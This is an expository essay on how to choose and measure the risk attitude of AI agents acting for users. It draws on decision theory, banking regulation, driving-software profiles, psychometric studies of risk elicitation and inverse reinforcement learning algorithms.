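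In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the certain rescue and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. Over 100 independent emergencies of this kind, though, always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than the 100 saved by always choosing the certain rescue is below 0.5%.

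Thoma argues that calling the responsibility shared does not solve the problem, because somebody still has to decide whether to treat the choice as one gamble or as a thousand. Users could fairly object to answering for a gamble they would have refused, while a designer who made the agents cautious out of respect for users could fairly object to answering for the 10,000 lost on average as a result.

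The high total also doesn't help the roughly 500 users who get nothing, unless someone shares it out. A developer could do this with money by collecting all the winnings and paying each user 45, which is more than the sure 40, and would run out of money less than once in a thousand tries. But no one can share a successful operation with the patients whose operations failed. The designer's argument is therefore strongest where winners can compensate losers, or where someone is legitimately responsible for the total, as a rescue service is.

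A single user can also be in the designer's position. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse one flip but accept a hundred, because the average gain is $125 per flip (the paper's figure of $250 is a mistake) and the chance of losing money over a hundred flips is only about 7%. Someone who delegates hundreds of small decisions to an agent may therefore want it to take more risk than they would take in any one of them.

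### When the copies fail together

Thoma's argument assumes that the gambles are independent, but gambles taken by copies of the same agent may not be. The copies have the same training and may misread the same situation in the same way. Suppose a common flaw makes all 1,000 gambles fail together one time in ten, and each gamble otherwise pays off with probability 5/9. Every user still has a 50% chance of winning, and the total still averages 50,000. But the chance of a total below 40,000 rises from one in ten billion to one in ten, because the total is zero whenever the flaw occurs.

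In the extreme case, all the gambles depend on a single event, so the total is either zero or 100,000. The designer with k = 2 then values the total at 25,000 and prefers the sure 40,000, just as the individual user would.

A shared mistake about the odds can do damage even if the gambles are independent. If every agent puts the chance of winning at 50% when it is really 35%, the total averages only 35,000. Risk-neutral agents will then almost certainly do worse than agents that took the sure 40, and adding more copies makes this more certain.

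Automated trading has already produced such correlation. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite flash crashes, which are sudden price collapses in markets dominated by fast trading programs, and warn that a few companies' models may come to make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. A developer who wants to justify risk-neutral agents by pooling therefore needs evidence of how often the copies fail at the same time, which a good average record for each copy does not provide.

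### Choosing for people whose attitude is unknown

A developer usually has to set a starting level before knowing anything about a particular user. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, asks what people owe each other when they must choose without such knowledge. In one example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would bring great relief for a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. Buchak thinks a person could reasonably choose either treatment for himself but should choose ice for the acquaintance.

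She generalises this into the Risk Principle: if we know a person's attitude to risk, we should use it, and if we don't, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her view, we should assume this even after learning that most people would take the risk, if a sizeable minority would refuse it. With tastes, however, we may follow the majority, as when we buy ice cream for an acquaintance and choose the majority's favourite flavour.

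The principle sets a level only once someone decides which attitudes are reasonable. If the reasonable range runs from k = 1 to k = 2, the default is k = 2, and the agent will take a sure 26 over a gamble that averages 50. If the range stops at k = 1.2, the agent will take the same gamble over a sure 40. Buchak says some attitudes are clearly unreasonable, such as never leaving home for fear of an accident, but she doesn't think we can draw a precise line, so a developer who adopts her principle still has to choose an upper limit for k.

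Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle treats losses as more serious than missed gains. A client whose adviser is too cautious has also lost a chance of being much better off. They argue that counting this as less important than exposure to a loss is already risk-averse, so the default depends on the developer's own attitude to risk.

They also say that Buchak doesn't justify the asymmetry, and Thoma makes a similar complaint, but Buchak's 2017 paper does offer a justification. Buchak argues that we owe people a justification whenever another choice would have turned out better for them, and a stronger one when they end up badly off. "It might have been a spasm" is a poor excuse to give someone in intense pain. She doesn't consider only the worst case, because a person who misses out on relief is owed some justification too. Her argument explains where the asymmetry comes from,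 but a critic who sees nothing special about bad outcomes can reject its main premise.

Other philosophers disagree about when the principle applies. Thoma reports that Luc Bovens allows people to choose more cautiously for others than those others would for themselves, even when the others' attitudes to risk are known. Hecht, another critic, permits bold choices for someone in poverty if the gamble offers a chance of a minimally decent life. Ordinary behaviour doesn't settle the disagreement, since a meta-analysis that Thoma cites found that people are sometimes more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves and sometimes bolder.

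Buchak's larger aim in the paper is to derive a theory of fair distribution from the principle, and some critics object to that step. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that her approach can override preferences that everybody shares and recommend choices that guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects the assumptions behind the derivation. The shoulder example could withstand both objections, but a developer who applies one default to millions of people is much closer to Nebel's case than to the shoulder example. Buchak (2026) has since presented a single framework for known and unknown risk attitudes that closely links risky choices for one person to the distribution of benefits among many.

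The Risk Principle best supports a cautious default that the agent drops once it learns its user's attitude to risk. It gives much less support to a permanently cautious agent, because Buchak defers to a person's attitude when it is known. How well anyone can learn a user's attitude therefore matters a great deal.

### Banks and the 97.5% rule

Regulators already set a level of this kind for banks. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank that uses its own models to set its capital against trading losses must calculate expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, at a 97.5% confidence level. The bank averages the worst 2.5% of outcomes, so α = 0.025. It must also calibrate the calculation to a year of severe market stress. The level is a minimum, and banks or their supervisors may be stricter.

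The case for letting a regulator choose a bank's level of risk aversion is that a failing bank hurts people who had no say in its trades. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) followed a financial crisis in which banks' capital was too small to absorb their trading losses. The Committee replaced value-at-risk, a threshold that losses should rarely cross, with expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of losses. It did so because value-at-risk doesn't reflect how large the losses beyond the threshold are. For bell-shaped losses, the change makes little difference, since expected shortfall lies 2.34 standard deviations from the mean and the 99% value-at-risk lies at 2.33. Expected shortfall is higher when extreme losses are more common than the bell curve implies.

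The rule uses this number to determine how much capital a bank must hold against its trades, and the bank's traders can still pursue high average profits. By contrast, an agent that used α = 0.025 as its objective would value the half chance of 100 at zero and take a sure dollar instead. A regulator could likewise limit the losses AI agents may risk, or require their owners to hold reserves, without deciding how each agent should weigh every gamble.

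The rule also applies directly only to banks that use their own models, and banks can use a standardised calculation instead. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that UBS and Bank of Montreal have done so. Proposed reforms would raise the use of internal models only slightly, according to *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026). The 97.5% level still affects the other banks indirectly, because the Committee also used it to calibrate the standardised approach.

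### Driving profiles

When drivers choose the risk level of a car's driving software, strangers bear part of the risk. In 2021, Tesla gave drivers who were testing its Full Self-Driving software, which needs constant supervision, a choice of three profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. For Assertive, Tesla listed a shorter following distance, more frequent lane changes and rolling stops, in which the car passes a stop sign slowly without halting. In early 2022, after meetings with the US road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable rolling stops, but drivers could still choose between profiles.

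The outcome resembles deference with guardrails, in that the driver chooses a style but the regulator removes an option that endangers other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that drivers may reasonably differ in caution but say that no car should be set to the risk attitude of someone who drives 30 mph over the speed limit.

Limits on boldness alone would not be enough, because caution about one outcome can mean recklessness about another. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a passenger who is extremely averse to being late. A car that acted on this aversion might speed to have the best chance of arriving on time. A "cautious" setting therefore needs to specify which losses it covers. The passenger can reasonably decide how much risk of being late to accept, but the risk of a collision also falls on people outside the car. Giving those people a say means combining their risk tolerances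 with the passenger's, which is a separate problem.

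## How well can a person's risk tolerance be measured?

Under Buchak's principle, an agent uses a cautious default only until it knows its user's attitude to risk. Economists and psychologists have spent more than fifty years studying how to elicit such attitudes. Questions about gambles produce the kind of number an agent needs, but the same person's number can vary a lot between methods and occasions. Asking people directly about their attitude to risk gives more stable answers, but not in a unit that an agent could use.

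### How each instrument gives a number

A multiple price list is a column of choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, in which the riskier one gradually improves. In the best-known version, from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), the safer gamble pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both gambles and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. A risk-neutral person takes the safer gamble in the first four rows and the riskier one from the fifth. A risk-averse person switches later, and the row where they switch indicates how risk-averse they are. Depending on the payoffs, 56% to 81% of Holt and Laury's participants were risk-averse.

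Someone who switches at the seventh row prefers the safer gamble when the chance is 60% and the riskier one when it is 70%. With a power distortion, the riskier gamble is better once p^k exceeds 1.50/3.35, or about 0.45, so this person's k lies between 1.57 and 2.25. The same switch corresponds to a CVaR level between 0.54 and 0.72, or to a CARA coefficient a between about 0.30 and 0.52 per dollar. These figures don't transfer equally well to larger sums. An even chance of $100 is worth about $34 with k = 1.57, but only about $2.30 with a = 0.30.

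An agent could ask similar questions about the kind of task it handles. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a travel assistant offer a choice between a journey that takes 14 or 16 hours and one that takes 8 or 20 hours. Both journeys have a 40% chance of the shorter time and average 15.2 hours. The assistant would then vary the options until the user switched. Pairs of gambles shown one at a time are easier to follow than a list, but each choice only sets a bound on the user's level of risk aversion. An analyst therefore has to estimate the level from many choices, perhaps with an algorithm that picks the most informative next pair.

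Decision analysts, who advise firms on large uncertain investments, have a quicker question. What is the largest x for which you would accept an even chance of winning x or losing x/2? Decision Science News' *Risk tolerance* credits it to Bob Clemen, whose textbook converts the answer into a CARA coefficient. At the largest acceptable x, the gamble has the same average utility as no gamble at all, which means

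exp(−a·x) + exp(a·x/2) = 2.

The solution is a ≈ 0.96/x, so x is close to 1/a, which analysts call risk tolerance and write as R. A person who would go up to $117 has a ≈ 0.0082.

Clemen's question works for CARA but not for the other two parameters. Under CVaR and the power distortion, the gamble's value is proportional to x, so the size of x never changes the decision. An agent with k below about 1.58, or α above 0.75, accepts the gamble at any size, and a more averse agent always refuses it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a German survey question with the same problem, about how much of a €100,000 prize to invest in an asset that is equally likely to double or halve. An agent with a power distortion would invest everything or nothing, again switching at k ≈ 1.58. A person's answer of €40,000 is informative, but a developer can't convert it into a value of k.

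Self-report is simpler, and usually involves people rating their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. An assistant could also ask about past behaviour, such as how early the user reached the airport for each of their last ten flights, though people remember surprising and unpleasant trips best. Direct observation avoids the memory problem. For example, an investing agent could read the user's trading history, which even shows the prices of the shares they didn't buy. But the history doesn't show which of those shares they considered, so the agent may infer preferences the user never had.

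### One answer, three predictions

Even a perfectly accurate answer to one question can leave the level open. Suppose a user is indifferent between a sure 40 and the half chance of 100. As the first section showed, that answer fits α = 0.83, k = 1.32 and a = 0.0082 equally well. The certainty equivalents for other chances of winning 100 are:

| Chance of 100 | Average payoff | α = 0.83 | k = 1.32 | a = 0.0082 |
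|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 90% | 90 | 88 | 87 | 85 |

An agent that can buy the 10% chance for 6 will buy it only if its developer recorded the user's answer as a CARA coefficient. With the CVaR level, the agent would pay nothing for the chance, because the worst 83% of outcomes are all zeros.

A second question helps if it concerns a gamble on which the predictions differ. Preferring the 10% chance to a sure 6 points to CARA, while preferring a sure 1 to the 10% chance points to CVaR. A question about the 90% chance would be almost useless, since the three predictions are within 3 of one another. Price lists can have the same weakness. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, cite a warning that Holt and Laury's list may fail to distinguish a curved utility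 function from distorted probabilities. Their study counted each person's choices instead, which avoids the problem but doesn't produce a level for any particular objective.

### Do different methods agree?

In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan (2020) gave 198 students in Innsbruck four tasks with real prizes. The students completed a price list, chose between a gamble and various sure amounts, and picked one gamble from a menu of six. They also collected boxes worth €0.50 each, one of which hid a bomb that would wipe out their earnings. For each of the six pairs of tasks, the researchers checked whether a single level of risk aversion could explain both of a student's choices. It could for an average of 2.8 pairs per student, compared with 1.3 for simulated students who chose at random.

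Another simulation drew each answer separately from all the students' answers to that task, so the simulated students had no personal level. The result looked much like the real data. The tasks were only weakly correlated (0.22 to 0.37), so a student's level in one task was a poor guide to their level in another. Confusion also played a part, since nine students chose a sure €10 over a sure €19.25 in the last row of the price list.

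In 2017, Andreas Pedroni and colleagues called this kind of disagreement the risk elicitation puzzle. According to Holzmeister and Stefan, that study compared six methods and found substantial variation even after allowing for measurement error and for how good people were with numbers. Holzmeister and Stefan doubt that "inconsistent" is the right word for it. The students in their own study rated the riskiness of each choice straight after making it, and these ratings tracked the levels inferred from the choices. The students seem to have known that they were taking more risk in one task than in another. But that doesn't help a developer decide which task shows the level the agent should use.

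The gap is wider between gambling tasks and self-report. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures over a full day. The average correlation between self-reported risk attitudes and behavior in the tasks was 0.06. If scores follow a bell curve, then given two people, the one who reports being more willing to take risks will also take more risk in a typical task only about 52% of the time. The tasks also barely correlated with each other, at 0.08 on average.

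Measurement error partly explains why different measures of risk tolerance disagree. Bokern and colleagues tested 4,282 Dutch adults and used repeated measurements to correct for this error. The correction raised correlations between paid gambling tasks from 0.20–0.45 to 0.30–0.88, so some tasks that seem to disagree are mostly noisy measures of the same thing. It raised correlations between the paid tasks and self-reports much less, from 0.09–0.26 to 0.11–0.39. The tasks and self-reports therefore seem to measure partly different things, and more careful testing would not make them agree.

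Noise can also make two methods of measuring risk tolerance disagree when a person's preferences are stable. Suppose someone slightly prefers a 50% chance of 100 to a sure 40. In a hurried choice, they might pick the sure 40 in 45% of attempts. When asked to value the gamble, they might take more care and name a sum below 40 only 20% of the time. Both methods correctly show that they lean towards the gamble, but a researcher who counts answers across many such people will conclude that choosing makes people more cautious than valuing does.

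*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 747 earlier experiments. On such overall counts alone, 80% to 90% of the experiments were compatible with stable preferences. Where the data also linked each person's choices to that person's valuations, the researchers rejected stability in roughly 80% of 84 groups of experiments. These rejections depend on assuming that preferences and noise both follow bell curves. If they hold up, a developer can't rely on a standard correction, because people were more cautious in their choices than in their valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the rest.

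### Stability over time

An agent may use a risk-aversion level for years after it is measured, so repeating the measurement should give a similar result. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people to estimate reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. Frey and colleagues had 109 of their participants repeat the whole set of tests after six months.

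| Type of measure | Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Six-month retest correlation (Frey and colleagues) | Average correlation with others of its type (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attitude | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency of risky acts | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Gambles and similar tasks | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The gambling tasks are the least reliable, even though most of them already combine many choices. The reliability of reports of risky acts varies a lot by topic: it is 0.91 for smoking and 0.18 for ethical matters. Across all types, the average correlation between two measures was only 0.17.

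A reliability of 0.25 means that three-quarters of the variation in scores is noise, so a developer shouldn't rely on any one user's score alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a user's true level lies a quarter of the way from the population average to the user's own score. If the average k is 1.3 and a user's choices imply 2.1, the agent should use 1.5. This is a good statistical argument for the partly adjustable default, the option in Clatterbuck and colleagues' list that moves only some of the way towards the user.

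Repeating a test also makes the measurement more reliable. If the errors are independent, raising reliability from 0.25 to 0.80 takes twelve sittings, while raising it from 0.61 to 0.80 takes only three. Few users would answer lottery questions twelve times before using an assistant for a routine task such as booking a flight.

### Hypothetical choices and real money

Most questions an agent could ask a new user would be hypothetical. Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes in their list by 20, 50 and 90. When the large prizes were hypothetical, people chose much as they had for a few dollars, but when the money was real they became sharply more cautious. Nearly all participants had made the hypothetical choices before the real ones, so the order might have contributed to the difference. Holt and Laury later collected new data without this problem, and large real prizes again made people more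 cautious than hypothetical ones did.

People who answer a set-up quiz may therefore overstate how much risk they would accept with a lot of their own money. But real payment does not solve the other problems. The students in Innsbruck and the Dutch adults played for real prizes, and their answers still varied widely from task to task.

### Testing the case for preset classes

Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on hypothetical lottery questions. They prefer people's actual behaviour and general self-reports, and they propose a system that needs no machine learning at the start. The user's answer to the 0-to-10 question places them in one of five classes. Someone who answers 0 or 1 gets an agent that sends them to the airport six hours before an international flight. For answers of 4 to 6 the agent allows three hours, and for 9 or 10 it allows one. The agent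 can later adjust to the user within its own field, but it doesn't apply what it learns about their investments to their health.

The Dutch study supports the preference for self-report. Bokern and colleagues compared people's answers to self-report questions and their choices in paid tasks with seven real behaviours, including saving, investing, debt and self-employment, using data mostly from official registers. Every self-report question was related to at least six of the seven behaviours, while no paid task was related to more than three. A person one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks was 11 percentage points more likely to hold investments.

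That is a useful difference between groups but a weak basis for classifying one person. About 30% of the sample held investments, so the figure for the bolder person is about 41%, and most people like them still hold none. Smaller studies that Bokern and colleagues review were less encouraging. No method was related to more than two of eight behaviours in a British sample of 661, or to any of six in a Dutch sample of 1,122. Sample size probably explains some of this. A correlation of 0.05 is detectable among 4,282 people but not among 661, though a link that weak won't tell an agent much about its own user.

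In *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026) asked 760 people how often they took various risks and measured about a dozen traits that might explain their behaviour. Self-reported general willingness to take risks predicted behaviour when considered alone, but added nothing once the analysis included the other traits. Impulsivity was the strongest predictor, followed by thrill-seeking and attitudes to health and social risks. The measures of behaviour and traits came from the same survey, so how people see themselves may have inflated some of the links between them.

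This result is also a problem for learning risk tolerance from behaviour. A person who smokes, drives too fast or misses flights on impulse may not want an agent that acts the same way. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that some users will want an agent to follow their stated preferences rather than copy their behaviour. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that records of behaviour also reflect opportunity, since only people with access to a car can drive it dangerously.

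Preset classes may outperform learned profiles, but this is a prediction, and Clatterbuck and colleagues call for research on it. The reliability figures give it some support, because fine distinctions based on noisy answers mostly reflect measurement error. But classes don't remove the noise. Suppose answers to the 0-to-10 question have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and a reliability of 0.61. The same person's answers on two occasions will then differ by three points or more about a quarter of the time, which always puts them in a different class. Smaller changes will also move some people into a different class.

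Somebody must also assign a level of risk aversion to each class. An answer of 3 shows that a user is more cautious than most people, but not whether the agent should use k = 1.3 or k = 2. Experts could label typical actions from very safe to very risky, as Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest, or a developer could show users what the agent would have done under each class in some realistic cases and let them correct the choice.

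Several questions about the field the agent will work in would probably work better than one general question. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several items were considerably more reliable than single questions, and Asp and colleagues found that attitudes to specific kinds of risk were more informative than a general risk attitude. VoxEU's *risk attitudes are context specific* recommends using a procedure as close as possible to the decision in question, and ideally at least two, to see how much the estimate depends on the method.

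### Client questionnaires in investment advice

Financial firms have long assigned people to risk classes. Frey and colleagues note that these firms often use self-report questions to meet the legal requirements for selling financial products. The European Union's MiFID II directive, for example, requires an adviser to ask about a client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses, and to recommend only investments that suit both. An AI agent would need both facts too, since a client may enjoy risk but be unable to afford the losses.

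The Netherlands requires pension funds and insurers to measure risk attitudes at least every five years. *A comparison of risk preference elicitation methods and presentation formats* tested whether a game gives different results from a traditional questionnaire among pension fund members in the construction sector. It found that the presentation mattered less than the elicitation method and the individual's characteristics. Two funds could therefore comply with the rule but, by choosing different methods, end up with different investment strategies for the same member. Repeating the measurement is sensible because the correlation between a person's earlier and later results falls as the time between them grows.

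There is less evidence that such questionnaires predict what clients do than their wide use suggests. Self-reported willingness to take financial risks is linked to holding investments, but the Dutch wealth records date from January 2020 and the survey from May and June, so people may have called themselves willing to take risks because they already owned shares. The link also doesn't show whether people would keep their shares during a crash, which is what an adviser most needs to anticipate.

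Bagaïni and colleagues report that few studies test whether measures of risk preference predict later behaviour, and *Mapping the Ecology of Risk* reports that few researchers check their instruments against choices people face in real life. Investment advice is a good precedent for asking clients about their risk tolerance regularly and for keeping tolerance separate from the ability to bear losses, but it is much weaker evidence that the risk class a client is assigned is the right one.

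### Is a designer easier to measure than a client?

A developer that sets one level for an agent may still face these problems, even with fewer people to ask and more time to ask them. *Corporate Risk Attitudes* (2022) describes analysts who interview the manager of an oil exploration unit to find the unit's risk tolerance. Managers in the same firm often give very different answers, so one may reject an investment that another would accept. A developer that let each product team answer for its own agent could expect similar disagreement.

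Many decision analysts instead work with senior officers on a single utility function for the whole firm. A rule of thumb for exploration units sets R at about a quarter of the annual budget. A unit with a $40 million annual budget would have an R of $10 million, or a = 0.0000001 per dollar. By Clemen's formula, it should accept an even chance of winning up to $9.6 million or losing half as much.

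The rule doesn't measure anyone's attitude to risk, and a quarter is only a convention. But unlike an adviser, who has to discover a level that already exists in a client's mind, a designer can propose one. The designer can then work out which bets the agent would accept and refuse at that level, and show the list to the people who will answer for the results. If they think the $9.6 million bet is reckless, they can lower R and go through the list again.

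## How can an algorithm infer the level from a person's choices?

A designer can propose a level and check it against a list of bets, but an agent with thousands of users must estimate each user's level without an analyst. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the objective that best explains a person's choices. Most such methods assume that the person maximises average reward, so they wrongly treat caution as part of the reward, for example as an exaggerated dislike of being near other cars. A few methods estimate the attitude to risk separately. In simulations they usually find the right attitude, sometimes within about 100 questions, but they rely on assumptions that real users may not meet.

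### Learning from a minute of driving

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which ten people drove a simulated car behind a leader that made one of five randomly chosen movements every two seconds. Participants scored more for following closely but faced a heavy penalty for passing the leader. Some dropped back just before each change in case the leader slowed down, while others stayed close throughout.

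A driver may drop back because a collision seems very bad or because the driver gives bad outcomes extra weight. To separate the two, the researchers split each two-second cycle. Once the leader's new movement is visible, no uncertainty remains, so the driver's response depends only on how bad each outcome seems to the driver. The algorithm estimates this from these moments and then estimates the risk attitude from the 0.3 seconds before the leader's next change in movement.

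The estimated attitude is a set of probability distributions over the leader's five movements, and the driver acts as if the worst distribution in the set were true. For a risk-neutral driver, the set contains only the true distribution. CVaR is the special case in which no probability can exceed 1/α times its true value, so a developer who wants a single α would still have to fit one to the estimated set.

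The algorithm learned from one minute of each person's driving and predicted another minute. It predicted drivers' following distance better than a risk-neutral model did for eight of the ten participants, by up to about 30%, though for three of those eight the gain was 5% or less. For one other participant, its error was twice as large as the risk-neutral model's, and averaged over all ten, the two models' errors were almost equal (5.85 and 5.96). The study is good evidence that averages can't explain how some people drive, but weaker evidence that a minute is enough to measure any particular driver. The algorithm also rules out possibilities permanently, so if a cautious driver became risk-neutral halfway through, it would still classify them as cautious.

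### Choosing the questions

An algorithm can choose which gambles to offer a person instead of waiting for a situation that reveals their risk aversion. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) take this approach in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*. Their algorithm starts with a finite list of candidates, each of which combines a cost function with a risk measure. For decisions that unfold over time, a candidate also includes a discount factor, which sets how much less later costs matter. The algorithm can infer all of these together, but only by picking a combination from the list. They assume that the true combination is on the list and that the person always chooses the best option according to it.

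An algorithm can't learn about a person's risk aversion from a choice between two gambles with the same two possible results, because everyone prefers the gamble with the lower chance of the worse result. The options in a question must therefore have at least three possible results between them. For example, a choice between a sure 40 and a 50% chance of 100 has the possible results 0, 40 and 100.

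Cheng and colleagues prove that random questions eventually identify the true candidate. In their simulations with 36 candidates, this took up to 5,000 rounds. The algorithm converged much faster when it picked questions that separated the most likely candidates. Speed matters because, as they point out, a financial adviser can't expect a client to answer hundreds of questions.

In principle, six yes-or-no answers could single out one of 36 candidates if the person never made a mistake. Cheng and colleagues show that one multiple-choice question can be enough when the cost function is known. But their question needs one option per candidate, so for 36 candidates the person would have to compare 36 gambles over 73 possible amounts.

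### Candidates, questions and updates

Liu and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that users answer without error. In their method, the candidates are distortion functions, and each option is a portfolio with known probabilities of gains and losses. The algorithm starts by giving every candidate the same probability, then repeatedly asks the user to choose between two portfolios.

One of their example questions lists eleven loss quantiles for each portfolio. Portfolio A loses 13 units at worst and portfolio B loses 10, but B has larger losses than A over most of the bad half of outcomes. If losses are spread evenly between the listed quantiles, the choice depends on the CVaR level as follows:

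| CVaR level α | Average of the worst losses, A | Average of the worst losses, B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 9.75 | B |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 9.5 | Either |
| 0.3 | 8.33 | 9.17 | A |
| 1 (neutral) | 1.33 | 1.13 | B |

A user who picks B could be very cautious or not cautious at all, because the question separates α = 0.1 from α = 0.3 but not from risk neutrality. The algorithm therefore needs to choose questions that distinguish between the levels that are still plausible.

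It does this with a score based on regret, which is how much worse an option is than the better one under a given candidate. Under the candidate with α = 0.1, choosing A has a regret of 1.25, and under the candidate with α = 0.3, choosing B has a regret of 0.83. The question's score for this pair of candidates is the product of the two regrets, about 1.04. If the same option is better under both candidates, the score is zero.

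In most rounds, the algorithm takes the two most probable candidates and asks the question that scores highest for that pair. With a small probability ε, it picks two candidates at random instead. Without this exploration, it could keep comparing two wrong candidates.

After each answer, the algorithm multiplies each candidate level's probability by 1/(1 + e^(−κ)) if that level predicts the person's answer, and by 1/(1 + e^κ) if it doesn't. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The learning rate κ sets how much one answer shifts the probabilities.

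Suppose there are three equally likely candidates, κ = 2, and the user gives an answer that fits only the first. The algorithm multiplies the first candidate's probability by 0.88 and each of the others by 0.12, which gives 0.294, 0.040 and 0.040. Dividing these by their sum raises the first candidate's probability from 0.33 to about 0.79 and lowers the others to about 0.11 each. A second answer that fits only the first candidate would raise its probability to about 0.96. If the second answer instead fits only the other two, all three return to 0.33.

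The size of the regret doesn't affect the update, so a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one. Liu and colleagues recommend setting κ to ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the lowest chance that the user picks the option they really prefer. A κ of 2 suits someone who picks that option at least 88% of the time. The experiments use κ = 0.2, which corresponds to 55%. With that value, the same answer would raise the first candidate's probability from 0.33 to 0.38.

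### Why similar candidates are hard to separate

Two similar risk attitudes imply the same choice on most questions, and where their choices differ, the two options are close in value under both. For example, under power distortions with k = 1.3 and k = 1.4, a half chance of 100 is worth 40.6 and 37.9, so only a sure amount between those values separates the candidates. With a sure 39.25, each candidate's regret for the wrong choice is about 1.4, and the score is about 1.8. For k = 1 and k = 2, the values are 50 and 25, and a sure 37.5 gives a score of about 156.

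Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. The highest possible score for a pair of candidates shrinks with the square of the largest gap between their distortion functions, as long as the two curves don't cross more often as the gap narrows. Halving the gap then cuts the highest possible score to a quarter.

People also make more mistakes when they value two options almost equally. In one of the decision models that Liu and colleagues use, the chance of picking the preferred option is 1/(1 + exp(−β·regret)), where β measures how consistently the person chooses. With β = 0.1, a user would pick the option they really prefer 78% of the time on the k = 1 versus k = 2 question, but only 53% of the time on the k = 1.3 versus k = 1.4 question. Telling k = 1.3 from k = 1.4 would take dozens of times as many answers.

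For this reason, Liu and colleagues recommend a short list of clearly different candidates. A developer needs far fewer answers to place a person in one of a few classes, such as conservative, moderate and aggressive, than to tell whether k is 1.3 or 1.4.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of the true candidate approaches 1 exponentially fast. After m questions, with confidence 1 − δ, it falls short of 1 by no more than

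r(m) = (L − 1) · exp(−c·m + 2κ·√(2m·a)),

where L is the number of candidates, c = (2P − 1)·κ·2ε/(L(L − 1)), and a = ln((L − 1)π²m²/(6δ)), which grows slowly with m. The first term in the exponent grows in proportion to the number of questions and the second only slightly faster than its square root, so the first eventually wins.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The true distortion function is on the list.
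- The pool contains a question that separates each pair of candidates.
- No candidate is indifferent between the two options in any question, which rules out the example above if α = 0.2 is on the list.
- The user picks the option they really prefer with probability at least P, which must be above one half, on every question.

The errors can otherwise follow any pattern, so the user doesn't have to fit the formula with β.

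However, the bound is far too loose to justify a short questionnaire. The experiments use 19 candidates, κ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01. At 95% confidence, for a user who answers correctly 90% of the time, r(m) doesn't fall below 1 until about 200 billion questions, and the theorem guarantees nothing before then. The proof uses only exploratory questions that happen to compare the true candidate with a particular rival, and such a question comes up about once in 17,000 rounds. In practice, most of the information comes from the ordinary questions, which the proof doesn't count. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the method works eventually, but evidence about its speed has to come from experiments.

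### Simulated users

In these experiments, Liu and colleagues used simulated users with known risk attitudes instead of people, and built the questions from the historical performance of 100 stocks in the S&P 500. The 19 candidate risk measures included CVaR at three levels (α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), along with measures based on single quantiles and on the spread of outcomes.

In every reported case, the algorithm identified the simulated user's true risk attitude within roughly 100 rounds. It converged quickly when the user followed their real preference 90% of the time. At 60%, the probabilities fluctuated more, but the true attitude had the highest probability after about 100 rounds. Adaptive questions gave faster and more consistent results than random ones.

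The result for the 60% user probably depends partly on luck. Even if all 100 questions separated the true attitude from one rival, the user's answers would favour the true attitude by only 60 to 40 on average, and the rival would be ahead about 2% of the time. The real list has 18 rivals, and many questions don't separate the true attitude from all of them. After 100 questions, the algorithm would therefore infer the wrong attitude for some users this inconsistent.

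A hundred questions is also a lot to ask of a person, particularly when each one involves comparing two tables of quantiles. Fatigue could make the later answers less reliable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this source of error but don't measure it. They also train trading agents under various risk attitudes, but they choose those attitudes themselves. No experiment tests the whole process, from questioning a user to training an agent that trades on the user's behalf.

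### When the true attitude is not on the list

Real users' attitudes won't exactly match any of the 19 listed. Liu and colleagues simulated users whose attitude was missing from the list, and the algorithm settled on a similar one. For example, it assigned α = 0.1 to a user with α = 0.05. Cheng and colleagues also found that well-chosen questions led to the nearest candidate. With random questions, the algorithm failed to settle on any candidate when the true value lay halfway between two on the list.

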